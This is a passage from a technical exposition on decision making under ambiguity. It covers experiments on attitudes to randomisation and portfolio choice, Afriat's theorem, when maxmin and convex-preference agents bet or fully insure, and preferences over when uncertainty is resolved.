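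Subjects evaluated tickets that paid 100 Taler, an experimental currency, if a named colour was drawn from a given urn. The last ticket, called a "chameleon ticket", became a yellow ticket (one that paid on yellow) for the unknown urn if a coin landed heads and a white ticket for the same urn if it landed tails. For each ticket, a subject made twenty choices between the ticket and sure payments from 2.5 to 97.5 Taler, which revealed the ticket's value to within 5 Taler. Dominiak and Schnedler counted a subject as liking randomisation if the subject valued the chameleon ticket above both the yellow and the white ticket, as disliking it if below both, and as neutral otherwise.

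The experimenters paid subjects for every choice instead of selecting one at random, so that no other source of chance could act as a hedge. Holding both a white and a yellow ticket also gives some protection against the unknown proportions, so they did not tell subjects in advance which tickets would come up. The share of uncertainty-averse subjects was similar to that in comparable experiments, which suggests few people hedged in this way.

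If Schmeidler's axiom describes how people treat the chameleon ticket, those who avoid the unknown urn should like the ticket. Dominiak and Schnedler could not reject the hypothesis that attitudes toward the urn and the ticket are independent, and their measures of association were, if anything, negative. In the published version, *Attitudes toward uncertainty and randomization* (2011), they report that most uncertainty-averse subjects were neutral toward randomisation and that some disliked it.

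Whether this counts against the quasiconcavity of I depends on how subjects understood the ticket. The description suggests that the coin is tossed before the draw and determines which bet the subject holds, whereas Schmeidler's axiom concerns a coin tossed after the draw. If the coin is tossed first, we would expect a maxmin agent to be neutral.

Dominiak and Schnedler draw a related distinction for Choquet agents with a convex capacity. These agents like randomisation if the coin is part of the consequences, as in the Anscombe–Aumann setting. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey showed that they are indifferent to it if the coin is part of the state, so that each state specifies both the result of the coin toss and the ball drawn. The data fit the second version better, but it does not account for the subjects who disliked the coin. Neither does Akita and Nakamura's model, in which an early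 toss leaves the agent no worse off when both bets depend on the same urn.

The experiment therefore casts doubt on the idea that people who avoid ambiguity see a coin flip as protection against it. It is weaker evidence about how they would value a payoff that is visibly the same in every state.

### Choosing portfolios

Experimenters can offer such payoffs without mentioning a coin by asking subjects to choose portfolios. David Ahn, Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv ran an experiment, published in 2014, in which 154 subjects each divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at varying prices. Each asset paid one token in one of three states and nothing in the others. Subjects knew that the second state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. They could avoid ambiguity entirely by buying equal amounts of the first and third assets.

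Dembo and colleagues reanalysed these choices without assuming any formula for the utility of money. They first tested whether each subject's choices could be explained by maximising some continuous and increasing function of the payoffs. A portfolio is revealed preferred to another if the subject bought it when the other was affordable, and strictly revealed preferred if the other would have cost less. The choices are consistent if no cycle of revealed preferences includes a strict one, a condition called the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

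Few people satisfy the condition perfectly over 50 choices, so Dembo and colleagues measured how close each subject came. Suppose a subject with a budget of 100 buys 20 units of the first asset and 40 of the second when their prices are 1 and 2. When the prices are 2 and 1, the subject buys 40 and 20. Each portfolio would have cost only 80 in the other situation, so the choices imply that each is strictly preferred to the other, which is a contradiction. If we count only alternatives that cost at most 80, neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. This subject's consistency score is 0.8, meaning that inconsistent choices waste up to 20% of the budget.

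Dembo and colleagues computed the same kind of score for narrower classes of functions. The broadest class they relate to ambiguity requires only that the subject treat the two ambiguous states alike and never choose a portfolio that is worse than another given the known probabilities. This class includes multiple-prior rules and the smooth ambiguity model. A narrower class, probabilistic sophistication, covers subjects who judge portfolios by a single prior but need not maximise expected utility. The natural prior in this experiment gives each state a probability of 1/3.

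They also tested one specific rule. If u is the utility of a payoff, x₂ the payoff in the known state, and x_min and x_max the smaller and larger payoffs in the ambiguous states, the rule's value is

⅔α u(x_min) + ⅓u(x₂) + ⅔(1 − α)u(x_max).

At α = ½, the rule is expected utility with equal probabilities. For any higher α it is a maxmin rule, and for any lower α the agent seeks ambiguity. The rule is called kinked because its indifference curves have a kink where the two ambiguous payoffs are equal.

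| Class of rules | Scores above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Kinked rule | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Better of the previous two | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Broad multiple-prior class | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

A broader class always fits at least as well as a narrower one inside it, so some of the increase from 28.6% to 68.2% is automatic. To find out how much, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects whose departures from probabilistic sophistication were random. Allowing multiple priors improved real subjects' scores more than those of simulated subjects with similar scores, so real departures from a single prior are partly systematic.

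The kinked rule explained the choices of 66 subjects better than probabilistic sophistication did, and did worse for 69. The best-fitting values of α were mostly between 0.45 and 0.65, with a median slightly above ½. An agent with α = 0.6 behaves like a maxmin agent who thinks each ambiguous state has a probability of at least 0.27, not far from 1/3. So although many subjects depart from expected utility, their aversion to ambiguity is usually mild.

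One clear exception was a subject who bought nearly equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets almost every time, but a different amount of the third asset. This subject's score was 0.66 under expected utility, 0.85 under the kinked rule and 0.93 in the broad class.

Ambiguity did not make people less consistent overall. The distributions of scores for basic consistency and for expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those in an otherwise identical experiment with 168 subjects who knew all three probabilities. Random payment is less of a concern here than in the urn experiments, because subjects did not know which budgets were coming and so could hardly coordinate their choices to hedge.

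### Why linear budgets cannot reject concavity

Fifty portfolio choices cannot show whether a subject's value function is quasiconcave. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if any continuous and increasing function explains a finite set of choices from linear budgets, then a concave one explains them too.

Let x_i be the portfolio chosen at prices p_i, and let p_i·x be the cost of a portfolio x at those prices, with each budget set to 1. Afriat showed that when the choices satisfy the generalized axiom, there are numbers U_i and λ_i > 0 such that

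U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i(p_i·x_j − 1) for all choices i and j.

Now define

V(x) = min over i of {U_i + λ_i(p_i·x − 1)}.

V is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions, and it is increasing because prices are positive. The inequalities give V(x_i) = U_i. Any portfolio x affordable in situation i has p_i·x ≤ 1, so V(x) ≤ U_i. The subject's choice x_i therefore maximizes V among the affordable portfolios.

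If an indifference curve has a dent, an agent facing a straight budget line never chooses a point inside the dent, so we can fill it in without changing any observed choice. The same construction works when the budgets are shrunk to allow for inconsistencies. It also works when we require V to treat the states alike, provided we add copies of each choice with the states relabelled.

For example, an agent who cares only about the largest of the three payoffs loses by hedging and always puts the whole budget into the cheapest asset. A risk-neutral expected utility maximiser who thinks the states equally likely makes the same choices, but neither gains nor loses by hedging. One of the 154 subjects behaved in this way with only a few exceptions. Dembo and colleagues describe this subject's choices as consistent with risk neutrality, but the choices are equally consistent with caring only about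 the largest payoff.

Concavity can affect the fit only when we combine it with a specific formula, such as the kinked rule. If that rule is right, a best-fitting α above ½ is some evidence of a taste for hedging. A high score for the broad class is no evidence of such a taste, because the class includes agents who seek ambiguity as well as those who avoid it.

The portfolio data do not isolate the effects of shifts and scaling either. An extra token in every state raises utility by the same amount in each state only if u is linear, which Dembo and colleagues do not assume. The broad class includes rules with constant, increasing and decreasing ambiguity aversion.

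The scores can bound how well a rule would fit even if nobody has tested it directly. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth ambiguity model, because its predictions depend jointly on u, the transforming function h and the weights on the priors. But expected utility is a special case of the smooth model, and the smooth model belongs to the broad class if it treats the ambiguous states alike. In that case, the share of subjects whom the smooth model would fit with a score above 0.9 lies between 28.6% and 68.2%.

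## Betting and insurance among agents

When several agents can trade, the shapes of their value functions determine whether they will bet with one another. Suppose they share one good, and its total amount is the same in every state. An allocation gives each agent a bundle, which is a list of the agent's consumption in each state. Under full insurance, each agent's consumption is the same in every state. Any other allocation is a bet, because if one agent consumes more in one state than in another, some other agent must consume less. An allocation is efficient if no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

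If the agents maximise expected utility and are strictly risk averse, they can gain by betting exactly when their priors differ. In *Sharing Beliefs*, Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999) found this puzzling, because people disagree about the probabilities of many events but rarely bet on them. They suggested that many people avoid betting because they dislike uncertainty, and asked when maxmin agents would bet.

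### Sharing at least one prior

Suppose that each maxmin agent has a strictly concave utility function for consumption and that all priors give every state a positive probability. Billot and colleagues proved that full insurance is efficient, and every bet inefficient, if and only if at least one prior belongs to every agent's set of priors.

To see why a shared prior q is sufficient, take any allocation and replace each agent's bundle f with its expected value under q. The new allocation is feasible, because the expected values add up to the fixed total. No agent is worse off, since

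V(f) ≤ E_q[v(f)] ≤ v(E_q[f]).

The first inequality holds because a maxmin agent uses the worst prior in the set. The second is Jensen's inequality, which is strict for any agent whose consumption varied, so the bet was inefficient.

For the converse, suppose one agent thinks the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.45 and another thinks it is between 0.55 and 0.7. If they bet a small sum ε at even odds, with the first agent taking black, each expects to gain at least 0.1ε under every prior in their set. The added risk lowers each agent's utility by an amount proportional to ε², so both gain if ε is small enough. But if the ranges are 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.45 to 0.7, they overlap, so no odds attract both agents even though their beliefs differ.

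With more than two agents, a bet can benefit everyone even if each pair of agents shares a prior. Suppose there are three states and three agents, and agent i's set contains the priors that give state i a probability of at least 0.4. Any two agents share a prior, such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the first two, so no two agents can both gain by betting only with each other. But no prior belongs to all three sets, because the probabilities would add up to at least 1.2. If each agent receives 2ε in their own state and pays ε in the other two, the payments cancel out and each agent expects to gain at least 0.4 × 2ε − 0.6ε = 0.2ε. Billot and colleagues proved a separation theorem for any number of convex sets to show that such a bet always exists when no prior is common to all the agents.

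Large sets of priors are more likely to overlap. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024) proves a related result for two agents with multiple priors. If a trade would make both agents better off, at least one of them must have a small set of priors, and so be close to ambiguity neutral.

### Supporting priors

Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki (2008), in *Subjective Beliefs and Ex Ante Trade*, extended this result to convex preferences in general. Many of these preferences do not come with a set of priors that we could compare across agents, so they defined one from choices. A prior p is a supporting prior for an agent at a bundle f if

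V(g) ≥ V(f) implies ∫g dp ≥ ∫f dp

for every bundle g. If we treat the probabilities as prices, every bundle that the agent likes at least as much as f costs at least as much as f. The prior p* that we used to prove the dual formula has this property.

For a maxmin agent with a concave, differentiable v, the supporting priors at any positive sure level are the priors in C. For a variational agent they are the priors with zero cost, and for a confidence agent they are the priors with full confidence. An agent who uses second-order expected utility with a concave h has only one supporting prior, q.

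If all agents share a supporting prior, full insurance is efficient even when preferences are not convex. Suppose p supports every agent's sure amount, and another allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. At prices p, each agent's new bundle costs at least as much as the old one. For an agent who is better off, it costs strictly more, since otherwise a slightly cheaper bundle would cost less than the sure amount and still be better. The new bundles therefore cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because both add up to the same resources.

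This argument does not rule out bets that leave everyone indifferent. Two risk-neutral expected utility maximisers with the same prior are indifferent to betting with each other at fair odds, so all allocations are efficient. Strict convexity, under which a mixture of two equally good bundles is strictly better than both, rules out such bets.

Convexity is also used to prove the converse, that agents share a prior if a full-insurance allocation is efficient. Rigotti and colleagues derive this prior from the second welfare theorem, which says that when preferences are convex, suitable prices support any efficient allocation. These prices, rescaled to add up to 1, are the shared prior.

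### Convexity only where consumption is certain

The proofs above compare bundles only with sure amounts, so an agent's preferences between two uncertain bundles may not need to be convex. *Risk Sharing in the Small and in the Large* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, 2018) replaced convexity with a condition called strict pseudoconcavity at certainty. If V is smooth near a sure amount x, its slopes at x, rescaled to add up to 1, form a local prior, which the agent uses to judge small gambles. Under the condition, the agent strictly prefers x for sure to any uncertain bundle with expected value x under this prior.

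For example, with two equally likely states, let m be the mean of a bundle's two payoffs and let d be half the difference between them. A simplified version of one of Ghirardato and Siniscalchi's agents has the value function

V = m − 1.5 log(1 + d²/3).

This agent values (0, 6) and (0.19, 4.19) at 0.92 each but their even mixture at only 0.91, so V is not quasiconcave. The condition still holds because the agent values every uncertain bundle below its mean. Two such agents may start from uneven endowments, and one may welcome a trade that makes consumption more uneven, but all their efficient allocations provide full insurance. A four-state version of the rule also allows the preference for B over A in Machina's reflection example.

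Ghirardato and Siniscalchi proved that, for agents who satisfy this condition, every efficient allocation provides full insurance if and only if the agents share a supporting prior at every full-insurance allocation. Sharing one at a single full-insurance allocation is not enough, because an agent's supporting priors may change with the sure level. The earlier agent with I(a, b) = (0.4a + 0.6b)/(1 − 0.05(a − b)) gives the first state a weight of 0.45 in small gambles around (1, 1) and 0.55 around (3, 3). Two agents with these same preferences have no reason to bet with each other if each has 2 for sure. But if one has 1 for sure and the other has 3, they can trade to (0.9, 1.1) and (3.1, 2.9), which raises their values to 1.010 and 3.010.

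### Full insurance from two properties

Fabbri and colleagues derived strict pseudoconcavity at certainty from properties of ambiguity attitudes. Their agents are risk neutral, so we can measure consumption in units of utility. If V is constant superadditive and positively subhomogeneous, then for every bundle f, every sure level x and every weight α between 0 and 1,

V(αf + (1 − α)x) ≥ V(αf) + (1 − α)x ≥ αV(f) + (1 − α)x.

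The first step treats (1 − α)x as a sure gain, and the second scales f down. The result is concavity at certainty, or concavity restricted to mixtures with sure amounts. The corresponding attitudes are decreasing absolute and increasing relative ambiguity aversion, both of which include the constant case.

If f is at least as good as x, the right-hand side is at least x, so moving part of the way from x toward f does not make the agent worse off. If at least one of the two properties is strict, the move makes the agent strictly better off. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi showed that, when V is smooth near x and its slopes there are not all zero, this strict improvement is equivalent to strict pseudoconcavity at x. Their theorem then gives the result on betting if V is also strictly monotone and locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slopes are bounded near each bundle.

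Fabbri and colleagues require a strict inequality for every bundle other than zero, but no normalised V satisfies this, because I(k) = k forces equality for sure amounts. It is enough to require strictness for uncertain bundles, because if f is a sure amount above x, any step toward it is already an improvement.

The corrected result covers some agents whose preferences are not convex. For example, for payoffs between 0 and 6, the agent with V = m − 1.5 log(1 + d²/3) is constant additive and strictly subhomogeneous but, as we saw, not quasiconcave. The result does not cover maxmin agents with more than one prior, because their indifference curves have a kink at certainty. Smoothness also leaves each agent with at most one supporting prior at each sure level, so agents share a prior only if their supporting priors are identical, and agents who disagree will bet.

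The smoothness condition also excludes Fabbri and colleagues' example of an agent who can influence the odds. Suppose two of the lobbying firms described earlier each have 2 for sure. Under the square-root rule, each firm values both (1, 3) and (3, 1) at 2.07, so both gain by betting on opposite standards, even though their value functions are strictly constant superadditive and homogeneous. Both firms satisfy concavity at certainty but not smoothness, because each value function has a kink at certainty, where the firm switches from lobbying for one standard to lobbying for the other.

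### Two identical agents who bet

Fabbri and colleagues also asked whether full insurance survives decreasing relative ambiguity aversion, and constructed an economy in which it does not. Two identical agents each have (0.5, 0.5). Let E₁ and E₂ be a bundle's expected payoffs when the first state has probability ¼ and ¾. The agents' value for the bundle is the largest of three numbers:

- 0.1 log(½ exp(10E₁) + ½ exp(10E₂))
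- the expected payoff when the first state has probability 1/9, minus 0.1
- the expected payoff when the first state has probability 8/9, minus 0.1.

At (0.5, 0.5) the three numbers are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, so each agent's value is 0.5. If the agents trade to (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), the first number rises to 0.512 for both. The value function is constant additive and positively superhomogeneous. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that decreasing relative ambiguity aversion may lead agents to bet even when they have the same beliefs.

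But these agents also seek ambiguity. The first number is the value under the smooth ambiguity model with the convex function h(t) = exp(10t). It exceeds the bundle's average payoff whenever the two payoffs differ, so the agents would accept any bet at even odds. If they traded all the way to (0, 1) and (1, 0), each would value the result at 0.789.

The agents also have no supporting prior at (0.5, 0.5). By symmetry, the only candidate gives each state probability ½, but at those prices (0.4, 0.6) costs the same as (0.5, 0.5) and is better. So although the agents have the same preferences, they do not share a belief in the sense the theorem requires, and full insurance is inefficient, as the theorem would predict. The example still shows that the two properties in Fabbri and colleagues' result cannot simply be replaced by constant additivity and superhomogeneity.

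We can test whether decreasing relative ambiguity aversion itself causes the betting by looking at agents who have it but dislike ambiguity. Second-order expected utility with h(t) = t + √t is superhomogeneous, as we saw earlier. The table compares it with other rules, using equal weights on the two states. All the agents value (0.5, 0.5) at 0.5.

| Agent | Relative ambiguity aversion | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
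|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues' example | Decreasing | 0.512 | 0.789 |
| h(t) = t + √t | Decreasing | 0.498 | 0.382 |
| h(t) = √t | Constant | 0.495 | 0.250 |
| Exponential | Increasing | 0.495 | 0.380 |

Only the agents in the first row gain from the bet. For agents with h(t) = t + √t and a common prior q, every bet is inefficient. Since h is strictly concave, these agents value an uncertain bundle strictly less than its expected value under q. Replacing each agent's bundle with that expected value, as in the maxmin proof, makes everyone whose consumption varied better off.

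That replacement argument works for any risk-neutral agents who value every uncertain bundle below its expected value under the same prior, whether or not they like to hedge. Such agents are ambiguity averse in Ghirardato and Marinacci's sense, with a common benchmark prior. Decreasing relative ambiguity aversion permits betting because agents who have it may also seek ambiguity, but it does not cause betting by itself.

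Superhomogeneity restricts mixtures with the worst outcome, whereas agents deciding whether to bet start from a positive sure amount. For the agent with h(t) = t + √t, concavity at certainty fails near the worst outcome. This agent values an even mixture of (0, 4) and a sure 0.01 at 0.835, below the average of their separate values, 0.854. But strict pseudoconcavity holds at 0.01, because the agent prefers a sure 0.01 to any uncertain bundle with the same expected value. So although concavity at certainty is sufficient for the theorem, given smoothness and strictness, it is not necessary.

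### Learning the outcome early or late

The same two properties also determine whether an agent wants to learn the outcome of a bet early. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, studied agents who value a consumption plan period by period:

V_t = u(c_t) + βI(V_{t+1}),

where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that only consumption in period t + 2 is uncertain, that its utility profile is φ, and that consumption in period t + 1 has the sure utility a. The agent learns the outcome in either period t + 1 or period t + 2 and cannot act on the information in the meantime.

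If the agent learns early, the value in period t + 1 is a + βφ, which depends on the outcome, so the agent in period t assigns it the sure equivalent I(a + βφ). If the agent learns late, the value in period t + 1 is a + βI(φ) whatever the outcome. When a is at least 0, constant superadditivity and subhomogeneity give

I(a + βφ) ≥ a + I(βφ) ≥ a + βI(φ),

so the agent weakly prefers to learn early. This is the earlier proof of concavity at certainty with β in place of α, and a in place of (1 − α)x.

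For example, let φ be (0, 4) and let β be 0.9. The exponential agent values early resolution at a + 0.666 and late resolution at a + 0.607, so it prefers to learn early for every a. The agent with h(t) = t + √t, which is superhomogeneous, slightly prefers late resolution if a is 0 (1.528 versus 1.517), but prefers early resolution if a is 1 (2.722 versus 2.528).

Strzalecki proved that, among agents who satisfy Schmeidler's axiom, only maxmin agents, including expected utility maximisers, are always indifferent to timing. To see why in the case of unbounded utilities, suppose that I(a + βφ) = a + βI(φ) for all a and φ. Setting a = 0 gives I(βφ) = βI(φ), so I(a + βφ) = a + I(βφ), and I is constant additive. Together with Schmeidler's axiom, this makes I concave. The value of a scaled profile is then a concave function of the scale factor, and it agrees with a straight line at every power of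 β. These powers range from near zero to arbitrarily large numbers, so the function and the line agree everywhere. I is therefore homogeneous as well as constant additive, which gives the maxmin rule.

This result complicates explaining asset prices by ambiguity aversion. Many economists explain the same prices by a preference for resolving uncertainty early, and adding ambiguity aversion to this type of model also changes the agent's attitude to when uncertainty is resolved, except under maxmin. With Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule, one parameter determines both attitudes. Strzalecki therefore warns that when such a model fits the data, it is hard to tell how much of the fit comes from ambiguity aversion.
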